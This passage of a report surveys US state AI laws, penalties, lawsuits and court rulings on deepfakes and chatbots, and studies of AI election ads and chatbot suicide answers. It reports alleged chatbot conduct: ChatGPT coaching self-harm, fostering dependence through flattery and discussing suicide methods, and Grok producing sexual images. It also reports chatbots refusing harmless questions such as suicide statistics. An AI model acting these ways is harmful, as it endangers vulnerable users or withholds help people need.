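| New York's 2026 ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors | $25,000 per violation |
| Illinois HB 1806 (AI therapy) | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406, for AI providers | $15,000 |
| Utah HB 452 (mental health chatbots) | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for violating an order |
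| Texas HB 149 | $12,000 if curable, $200,000 if not, plus $2,000 to $40,000 per day if it continues |
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The figure for New York's 2026 law comes from Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the signed text. The other figures come from Orrick. All are maximums, so a court can order less. Penalties under New York's 2025 law go into a suicide prevention fund, according to Ryan and colleagues.

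The two frontier model laws have the largest penalties per violation, but they apply to the richest companies. SB 53's penalty is for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue, so it could hurt them less than a $10,000 penalty would hurt the developer of a small therapy app.

Some laws specify no penalty, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data, and Michigan's rule on labelling AI in political advertisements. An attorney general might still be able to enforce such a law through a general consumer statute, but a company can't tell from the law itself what the penalty for a breach would be.

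### Lawsuits by injured people

A private right of action matters most when an attorney general has too few staff or too little interest to bring a case. StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government, reported that experts think AI and data laws can be weaker without one. Maine's attorney general, Aaron Frey, wrote that a private right of action has a "significant deterrent effect".

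Under California's SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. Because the sum is fixed, plaintiffs don't have to put a dollar value on their distress. The fees may matter more, because few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $1,000. According to Orrick's November 2026 update, California kept these amounts when it amended the law that year.

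New Hampshire's HB 143 also sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation, which a child or parent can claim from the chatbot's operator. Colorado sets a minimum of $150,000 for intimate deepfakes. A victim there can recover that amount or their actual losses, whichever is greater, from a person who disclosed the image or threatened to, plus any money that person made from it. North Dakota instead sets a maximum of $10,000 per defendant.

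A high minimum is useful only against a defendant who can pay it. A teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate is unlikely to have $150,000. A chatbot company can easily pay $1,000, but it may face thousands of claims.

### Court orders

Under New York's 2026 chatbot law, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, make the company refund customers and take away the company's profits. The enforcement clause in the New York State Senate's text also lets the court order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. Levy's Associated Press report lists shutting down the chatbot among the possible penalties.

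Such an order could cost a large company far more than the $25,000 penalty. If the company had trained its main model on data it obtained unlawfully from children, it might have to withdraw the model and train another. A court might hesitate to order that if only a small part of the training data had been obtained unlawfully, and the company would certainly argue that the order was disproportionate.

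Other states' orders are narrower. In Minnesota, a person who ignores a court order about an intimate deepfake can be fined up to $1,000 a day. Arizona lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a recording is a deepfake, which may help the candidate more than damages would in the last weeks of a campaign. Texas's attorney general can cancel a state agency's contract with a supplier whose AI system causes the agency to break the rules on government AI.

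Licensing boards have similar powers over professionals. A Nevada therapist who breaks the state's AI law faces discipline for unprofessional conduct, and a California estate agent who hides digital changes to a photograph of a house can lose their licence.

### The same failure under two laws

Suppose a faulty update stops a companion chatbot from showing its crisis notice. Before the company notices, 2,000 users mention suicide and none is referred to a hotline. California's law counts violations, while New York's 2025 law counts days. If each law applied to all 2,000 users, the sums would be:

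| How long the fault lasts | California SB 243 | New York's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2 million | $15,000 |
| 10 days | $2 million | $150,000 |
| 200 days | $2 million | $3 million |

California's figure is $2 million (2,000 times $1,000), however long the fault lasts. New York's grows by $15,000 a day, regardless of how many users the fault affects, and overtakes California's on the 134th day. Under a per-day rule, a company therefore pays little for a short failure on a huge service, but it has a strong reason to fix the fault quickly.

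The California figure assumes that all 2,000 users sue and prove an injury. A user who saw no notice but wasn't harmed probably couldn't claim. If only 20 users succeeded, the fixed sums would total $20,000. But if a user died, the family's actual losses could be far more than $1,000.

New York's total penalty also depends on what counts as a violation. Orrick describes the penalty as up to $15,000 "per day in violation", but Ryan and colleagues describe it as "per day per violation". If a fault lasted ten days and a court counted each of 2,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $300 million instead of $150,000. The smaller figure seems more likely for a single fault. The same question arises under New York's 2026 law. Offering an unsafe feature to 2,000 children could count as one violation, with a $25,000 penalty, or as 2,000 violations, with penalties totaling $50 million.

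### Cure periods and caps

Texas's HB 149 gives companies a cure period, which is time to correct a violation and avoid the penalty. A company that receives notice of a curable violation and fixes it in time pays nothing. If it doesn't fix the problem, and the violation continues for another 30 days, it could owe $12,000 plus up to $40,000 for each of those days, a total of about $1.2 million. At the lowest daily rate, the total would be at most $72,000.

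This makes Texas's law much milder than its largest penalties suggest. A company can wait for a notice before it complies, since a first curable violation may cost it nothing. Similarly, under New York's law on personalised pricing, a business can owe up to $1,000 per violation only after the attorney general has sent it a notice to stop. Orrick's summaries of SB 243 and New York's 2025 chatbot law mention no cure period, so an operator that repairs a broken crisis notice could still owe money for the time it was broken.

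In New Mexico, the penalty for an unlabelled deepfake in a political advertisement is up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $20,000 in total, so the maximum is the same for 2,000 violations as for 20. The threat of a criminal conviction probably matters more to a candidate there than the financial penalty, since a second conviction is a felony. Colorado's election law sets a minimum penalty of $100 per violation plus 10% of what the advertiser spent on the message, so the penalty for a $1 million advertisement would be at least $100,100.

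### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they take certain steps. In AI laws, the most common such step is disclosure. California's 2019 law on deceptive bots has a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but a business that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Utah gives similar protection to businesses that tell customers about generative AI without waiting to be asked. Most election deepfake laws likewise protect people who label the deepfakes. Compliance is cheap, so these laws cost an honest business almost nothing, whatever the stated penalty.

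Other protections depend on a company's role. Alabama criminalizes creating a private image of someone without their consent, but a developer isn't guilty solely because someone else used its technology to do it, according to a summary republished as Common Dreams' *Deceptive Audio or Visual Media (“Deepfakes”) 2024 Legislation* (2025). A tracker would list Alabama as a state with criminal penalties, although this law largely spares AI companies.

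### What the defendant must have known

Some laws impose liability only if the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. Texas's HB 149 applies to AI developed or deployed to intentionally incite self-harm, so the company with the broken crisis notice would owe nothing under it, however many users the fault affected. California's SB 1120, on health insurers' use of AI, carries criminal penalties only for wilful violations, according to Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide.

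Other laws set higher penalties for knowing violations. Colorado fines insurers up to $3,000 for using an algorithm that unfairly discriminates, and up to $30,000 if they do so knowingly. A Texas law on AI in health records sets penalties of $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 if the company knowingly used protected health information for financial gain.

California's SB 1119, a 2026 law, requires child safety audits of companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators will face up to $5,000 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one. The state can win without proving intent, which is a much lower bar than New Hampshire's requirement that the operator knew what the chatbot's message was meant to do. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue under parts of California's law.

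Audits could make it easier to prove what an operator knew. An operator that receives a report describing a danger to children and does nothing can hardly claim later that it didn't know. Companies may therefore want their auditors to write as little as possible, so the value of the law will depend partly on how independent those auditors are.

### Tennessee's proposed felony for training chatbots

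A proposal in Tennessee would have made certain kinds of chatbot training a felony, but it probably did not become law in that form. Taft's list of 12 August 2026 includes only one AI law for Tennessee, the ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people's voices and likenesses through civil lawsuits. Tobey and colleagues' September list of states with companion chatbot laws doesn't include Tennessee.

Neither list is conclusive. Taft's list is selective and omits a Tennessee law on mental health chatbots that Tobey and colleagues record. Legislators could have moved a weaker version of the proposal into that law or another bill.

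In Texas, it is already a felony to use a child's image with intent to train AI to produce child sexual abuse material, according to Orrick. That offence concerns a clearly criminal purpose, whereas a felony for training a chatbot to behave in a certain way would affect much more ordinary product development.

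## What court records show about enforcement and validity

States and families suing AI companies over deepfakes and chatbots have mostly used laws older than generative AI. Prosecutors have used the newer AI laws against individuals, but the fullest court records about those laws come from cases in which people and companies have tried to overturn them.

### Prosecutions for intimate deepfakes

Many of the best-known prosecutions involve schoolboys. In December 2023, police in Miami-Dade County, Florida, arrested two boys aged 13 and 14 who had allegedly made nude deepfakes of classmates. They faced felony charges under a 2022 state law against sharing altered sexual images without consent. Wired magazine reported that these appeared to be the first arrests of their kind in the country.

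In 2025, authorities in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, charged two boys with ten counts each of distributing AI-made images of girls at their middle school. Patrick Connick, the state senator who wrote the law, believed these were the first charges brought under it. The school had expelled one of the girls, aged 13, for attacking a boy she accused of showing the images to others.

Both cases rest on laws written for altered or AI-made images, but a conviction over a deepfake need not involve such a law. In December 2024, prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two boys with sexual abuse of children, a long-standing state offence, over about 350 images of some 60 girls.

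Public lawyers have also combined old and new laws. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's Unfair Competition Law. That decades-old law lets public lawyers sue a business for breaking almost any other law, including one on deepfakes. One operator, Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000.

### Grok's sexual images

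California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026, after users flooded X with sexual images made by Grok. Two days later Bonta sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. The letter cited California's civil law on sexual deepfakes, which legislators had strengthened with effect from 1 January, as well as older laws on child sexual abuse images and unfair competition. Such a letter warns that the state may sue. It doesn't need a judge's approval, and the company can dispute it.

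Virginia and Oregon filed lawsuits on 23 November, ten months after the uproar (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Both states rely on their general consumer protection statutes (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The defendants include X, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), formerly xAI.

Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most major developers use and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was under age. After the backlash, the company limited image generation to paying users, which Virginia argues only made the images profitable. The state also accuses X of misleading the public in January about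 changes meant to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes, because users could still make sexual images through a separate app and website.

SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the people who make such images should be prosecuted. Consumer law, unlike most deepfake laws, lets a state focus on what a company promised. To win on that point, Virginia would have to show that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, which is probably easier than showing that they knew about particular images. Rankin reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations, and the money the companies made from the violations.

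### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight suits rely on consumer protection laws, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents, friends or the authorities.

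According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and appear compassionate so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that the company failed to adequately disclose known risks. The states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages.

Some of them also want to restrict development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. The Associated Press headline *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points to another complaint that has little to do with children. A consumer statute seems an awkward basis for controlling a company's research, so these demands are probably harder to win than the claims about misleading safety promises.

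OpenAI answered that it already has parental controls, break reminders and special protections for teenagers. According to Levy, the company says teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. However, the average can be low even if a small number of users spend far more time on it, and the states' allegations mainly concern vulnerable people.

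Of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI, all but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article based on the newsletter Platformer. The two suing over Grok are Democrats. The group suing OpenAI is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who acted against Meta in 2023. The action against Meta helps explain the choice of law, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety.

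None of the eight states had a companion chatbot law in force when it sued, though Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had each passed one. Even Ohio or Alaska could have brought much the same case.

| Action | Began | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's charges against two boys | 2025 | AI-specific law |
| California's letter to xAI | January 2026 | AI-specific and older laws |
| Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI | May 2026 | older law on practising medicine |
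| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | older consumer law |
| Virginia's and Oregon's suits over Grok | November 2026 | older consumer law |

### Lawsuits over suicides

Families have also sued under older law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). She alleged that the company had designed an addictive product without adequate protection for children, and that the chatbot had drawn Sewell into sexual and emotional exchanges. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer law.

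Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, as it protects the dialogue in a film or video game. On this view, users have a right to receive the words even if no human wrote them. The company also argued that its app was a service, not a product, which would defeat the product liability claims. Google said it had not built or run the app.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also allowed product claims about defects in the app's design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not about the ideas in the conversations. Google remained in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied technology and helped the company.

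In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as had families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Because they settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. Their claims in the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, include product liability, negligence and unfair competition. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, discouraged him from telling his family and offered to help write a suicide note. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never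 ended the conversations.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards. The company also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

That last defence matters for the crisis protocol laws because a chatbot that referred a user to help 100 times might have satisfied the referral duty in California's SB 243, which was not in force when Adam died. The Raines' case is about whether the rest of the conversation was dangerous, which a referral doesn't settle. Levy's and Xinhua's October 2026 reports on the states' suits mention no verdict or settlement in *Raine*, so the case was probably still pending. By then OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

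### The free-speech case against election deepfake laws

The First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to remove protection from speech just because it is false. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but they usually involve actual harm to somebody.

A law that applies to speech because of its subject must normally pass strict scrutiny. The state has to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Speech about candidates receives especially strong protection, so a law on election deepfakes is hard to defend in court.

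California's AB 2839 failed this test. Kohls, the maker of AI parodies who had questioned Alabama's law, challenged it alongside the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, and California did not appeal that order, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers. Mendez ruled for the challengers on 29 August 2025 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

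California argued that AB 2839 was narrow because it applied only to media a reasonable person would mistake for a real record, and because it allowed labelled parody. It compared such deepfakes to fraud and defamation. It also cited robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, in which a voice resembling Joe Biden's told people not to vote. Its expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for officials to correct them.

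Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but he found that the law went well beyond fraud and defamation because it applied to deepfakes that were merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm. It banned deepfakes that damaged a candidate but not ones that flattered one. Its rules were looser for candidates and broadcasters than for ordinary speakers, and almost anyone who received a deepfake could sue the person who passed it on.

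The state also failed to show that milder measures would not work. Mendez suggested limiting the law to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allowing only harmed candidates to sue. He also mentioned public education and fact-checking. The challengers' expert had named X's Community Notes and Grok as fact-checking tools already in use.

Fact-checking is the weaker part of this reasoning. A correction may reach few voters if a convincing deepfake appears the night before an election, and a defamation suit would take far too long. But under strict scrutiny the state bears the burden of proof, and a ban limited to lies about voting would have covered the New Hampshire calls that California cited as an example.

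### Hawaii's labelling law

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law, Act 191, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* on 30 January 2026, less than two weeks after the Yomiuri published its survey. She did so even though the act allowed deepfakes with a label, as most states' election laws do. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of the ruling.

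The law applied from early February of each election year until the general election, a much longer period than in most states. A video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who had altered existing footage also had to cite the original. A label that size could ruin a satirist's joke. According to *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026), one of the challengers, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor.

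Park, like Mendez, agreed the state had a compelling interest but thought fact-checking and voter education would restrict less speech. Hawaii's own expert accepted that better media literacy would help people recognise deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The state also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would already be defamation.

Park also found the law too vague. It punished people who recklessly ignored a "risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes, so speakers had to guess how officials would judge that risk. Other labelling laws may be easier to defend in court if they apply for shorter periods, require smaller labels and set clearer tests. But the ruling shows that a label requirement alone does not make a law valid, which should worry legislators in other states that rely on disclosure.

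### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's law is stricter than Hawaii's, banning some election deepfakes even if they are labelled, but it has lasted longer. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged it in 2024. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. Kohls could not show that the law threatened him, because he labelled his videos as parody, and Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. Provinzino also excluded a statement from the state's misinformation expert, who had used AI to help draft it and cited academic articles that did not exist.

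X separately challenged Minnesota's law in 2025 and later amended its challenge. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked a federal judge to dismiss the amended case, arguing that X still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution. These disputes concern standing, the rule that only someone with a real stake in a law can challenge it in federal court, and do not settle whether the law is constitutional.

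Montana's enforcement of SB 25, the Yomiuri's example of an election deepfake law, helped the challengers show that they had a stake in the case. Officials had acted on complaints during the 2026 primary, and Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that the committee that sued, Accountability in State Government, was accused of breaking the law. In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled that the committee and Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator who coordinates its advertising, had good reason to fear further enforcement.

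Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee, which planned to use AI in general election ads, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. Other Montana campaigns still had to label their deepfakes. The order is probably so narrow because the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), restricted orders that protect people who haven't sued. The case is not over, because Watters found the law only "likely" unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

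### The nudification ban

Laws on sexual deepfakes should be easier to defend than laws on political ones, since they protect privacy and rarely affect public debate. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images in *State v. Casillas* (2020), even under strict scrutiny. But that law punished people who shared images, while Minnesota's newer ban on nudification, in force from 1 August 2026, bars website operators and software developers from letting users make realistic nude images of identifiable people.

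xAI sued, arguing that the ban restricts free speech. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, Frank found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. He also ruled that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that the law would do it irreparable harm.

The federal appeals court for the region disagreed about the need for urgent relief and put the ban on hold on 2 October while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order doesn't decide whether the ban is constitutional. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users who allegedly evade them.

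### The argument from Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also overrides conflicting state laws. If a user posts a defamatory deepfake on X, the victim can sue the user but usually can't sue X for hosting it.

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. X and Rumble, a video site, argued that this made them responsible for their users' posts. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed, and the court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against the two companies. Because Section 230 was enough to decide the case, he did not rule on their free-speech claims. The court's *Stipulation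 and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) records a separate agreement on enforcement that the state reached with Kohls and the other individual challengers.

The two arguments threaten different laws because a free-speech ruling can protect the person who makes a deepfake, while Section 230 protects only the website that hosts it. Texas's 72-hour removal rule for intimate deepfakes could face the same Section 230 objection as AB 2655, since it also makes websites liable for leaving up what others have posted, but Mendez's ruling doesn't bind a Texas court. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act is much safer from that objection because the clause Mendez applied overrides only state law.

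Section 230 is less useful to companies whose own AI produces the harmful material. A user writes the prompt, but Grok generates the picture and ChatGPT writes the reply. A company would have to argue that this output is information provided by someone else, and courts have not settled whether it is. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss the *Garcia* case.

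### How many laws courts have stopped

By early December 2026, courts had struck down or blocked at least five state AI laws, wholly or in part. All five concern deepfakes.

| Law | Latest known ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (election deepfakes) | August 2025 | struck down |
| California AB 2655 (platforms' duties on election deepfakes) | August 2025 | unenforceable against X and Rumble |
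| Hawaii Act 191 (election deepfakes) | January 2026 | struck down |
| Montana SB 25 (election deepfakes) | September 2026 | blocked for two challengers |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | October 2026 | on hold during the case |

The broad trackers would count all five. MultiState's totals for 2024 and 2025 and NYU's for the first half of 2026 add up to about 350 new AI laws. Five is about 1.4% of that total, though the two organisations define AI laws differently. The share is higher among election deepfake laws. Ryan counted 33 states with such laws, and judges have ruled against those of three. In the California, Hawaii and Montana cases, every judge who considered the free-speech question sided with the challengers.

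These rulings do not remove any state from the Yomiuri's list, because California, Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana all have other AI laws. Some challenges have failed so far. A federal judge refused to block California's law on disclosing AI training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Federal government suits against states are a separate threat to state AI laws.

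### What court records miss

There seems to be no national count of deepfake prosecutions. Juvenile courts usually keep their files closed, which hides the outcome of many school cases. When a prosecutor charges an older offence, as in Pennsylvania, a search for the deepfake law won't find the case. Many state trial courts also lack good public search tools, so federal challenges by large companies are much easier to find than guilty pleas in county courts.

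Companies also change their products without a court order. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending. The lawsuit probably contributed, but bad publicity, new state laws or pressure from regulators may have too. Because the case settled, no court will examine the company's reasons at trial.

The absence of cases under a law is even harder to interpret. None of the legal actions described here enforces the crisis protocol laws of California or New York. Operators may be complying, or families may not know they can sue. A victim of an intimate deepfake may avoid court because a case would draw more attention to the picture. An attorney general who has read the California and Hawaii rulings may decide that prosecuting a campaign over an unlabelled deepfake isn't worth the risk of a court striking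 down the law.

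## What studies show about the laws' effects

No study published by early December 2026 seems to show whether a state's deepfake or chatbot law has changed what people or companies do. Such a study would have to compare behaviour before and after a law took effect, or between states with and without the law. Researchers have instead counted unlabelled political advertisements, asked chatbots questions about suicide and asked people about their experience of deepfakes. Their results show how common the targeted behaviour still is, but not how common it would be without the laws.

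### Labels on AI election advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. Advertisers had spent over $137 million on the 220 videos, compared with less than $50,000 on AI advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. The 2026 total later reached $187 million, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

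The group described its methods in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Its staff follow news reports, search for advertisements that carry an AI disclaimer, and watch for images that look AI-made. The group calls the resulting list an undercount. Searching for disclaimers makes labelled advertisements easier to find, so the true share of AI advertisements without a label is probably higher than the published one.

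That September release covered 164 advertisements, of which 69% had no label. The unlabelled ones accounted for 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with about $350,000 for the labelled ones.

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the unlabelled share was 73% by October. If the group only added to its list between the two counts, it found 56 more advertisements, and only about nine of them had labels. Labels should have become more common in those weeks, because many state laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and the 60-day period began on 4 September. But some of the newly found advertisements may have first appeared earlier.

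The September release doesn't separate states with disclosure laws from states without them, and neither do Rogelberg's and Greenwood's reports on the October count, so the figures can't show whether the laws work. Suppose half of the 220 advertisements ran only in states without a disclosure law, and none of those had a label. The labelled advertisements, about 59, would then make up more than half of the rest, which would suggest that the laws were working fairly well. If labels were instead equally common in both groups of states, the laws would seem to have had no effect, but the national share of advertisements without labels would still be 73%.

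Many AI advertisements probably ran where no rule applied. Ohio, which has no deepfake law, had the most expensive Senate race in the country, with just over $100 million spent in two weeks, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). AI advertisements also ran in a Senate race in Kansas and a House race in Missouri. Neither state requires disclosure, according to Higginbotham's *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (2026). Greenwood counts AI advertisements in 34 states and says that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, so at least four of the 34 had no such rule.

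Differences between states could also depend more on who was advertising in each state than on its law, because Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81% of the advertisements in October.

An unlabelled advertisement may also be legal. FiftyPlusOne, a blog about elections, points out that most of the laws cover only false depictions of candidates, and that many also require intent to harm. The Wesleyan list is much broader. Rogelberg says AI can replace stock footage of something as ordinary as a handshake, which few of these laws would require anyone to label.

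Some advertisers seem to have ignored a law that applied to them. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran a video in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, have an unflattering conversation in a park. The video names Blakeman's campaign as its sponsor but never mentions AI, although New York law requires that disclosure, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). The state Democratic Party filed a complaint with the Board of Elections in August.

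Oregon's disclosure law had no test case for its first two years. In July, OPB (2026), a public broadcaster, reported that the secretary of state's office was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who had posted a series of AI videos while running in a Republican primary for Congress. Lockwood had already lost the primary, so any penalty would come too late to help voters who saw the videos without a label.

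### How voters react to labels

Advertisers have a reason to avoid labels even when the law requires them. In 2024 Brennen's team at New York University showed people online advertisements for invented candidates in county elections. Some carried the label that Michigan requires, some carried Florida's, and some had no label. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were, how accurate the advertisements seemed, and whether they would share or report them. The labels might backfire on the candidates who use them, according to Marketplace (2024), an American business news programme.

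A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that viewers were more sceptical of an advertisement with an AI disclaimer, even if it contained no AI material, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The association's members make political advertisements and could benefit from looser rules, but the university experiment had a similar result.

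If labels reduce trust, a campaign that obeys the law is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. A small fine, such as New Mexico's maximum of $1,000 per violation, would do little to offset that disadvantage when an advertisement has a budget of half a million dollars. However, the experiments measured reactions to invented or test advertisements, not votes.

### Single questions about suicide

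In a 2025 study led by RAND, an American research institute, McBain and colleagues tested how three chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen mental health clinicians first rated 30 questions on a five-point scale by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The researchers then asked ChatGPT (4o mini), Claude (3.5 Sonnet) and Gemini (1.5 Pro) each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies in total.

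The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined to answer questions with very high risk, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with very low risk. Their replies to questions between those levels were less consistent. The guide *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that chatbots made errors both in what they answered and in what they refused to answer. Some replies gave direct answers about how lethal different methods were, but Gemini wouldn't say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT wouldn't suggest online resources for somebody with suicidal thoughts.

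RAND researchers used the same questions again in March 2026, with newer models. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,000 replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama. The researchers collected them through each chatbot's public website and through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build a model into their own products.

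| Risk of a direct answer | Answered directly on the public website | Answered directly through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

An AI classifier sorted the replies into direct and indirect. Human raters checked 300 of them and agreed with it on 96%.

The gap in the table probably comes from safeguards that companies add to their public websites. The API tests used no extra instructions or filters, so Cantor and colleagues expect most finished apps to fall between the two columns. They give the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to an AI character in a video game whose developer has prepared no response. California's SB 243 would probably require a crisis protocol for that character, despite the law's narrow exemption for video games. The law therefore matters most for small companies that build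 on someone else's model and might not think to add safeguards.

A direct answer isn't always bad. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a reply with a hotline number counts as direct, while a bare refusal counts as indirect even though it doesn't help the user. California and New York require a referral to a crisis service, so the percentages in the table don't measure compliance with either law.

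*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a study of 29 chatbots. Most offered emergency resources in response to suicide risk, but they often gave inaccurate information about those resources. Another study found that chatbots sometimes displayed crisis resources in lower-risk situations and missed more obvious danger. A chatbot with a crisis protocol could still fail in either of these ways.

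### Longer conversations

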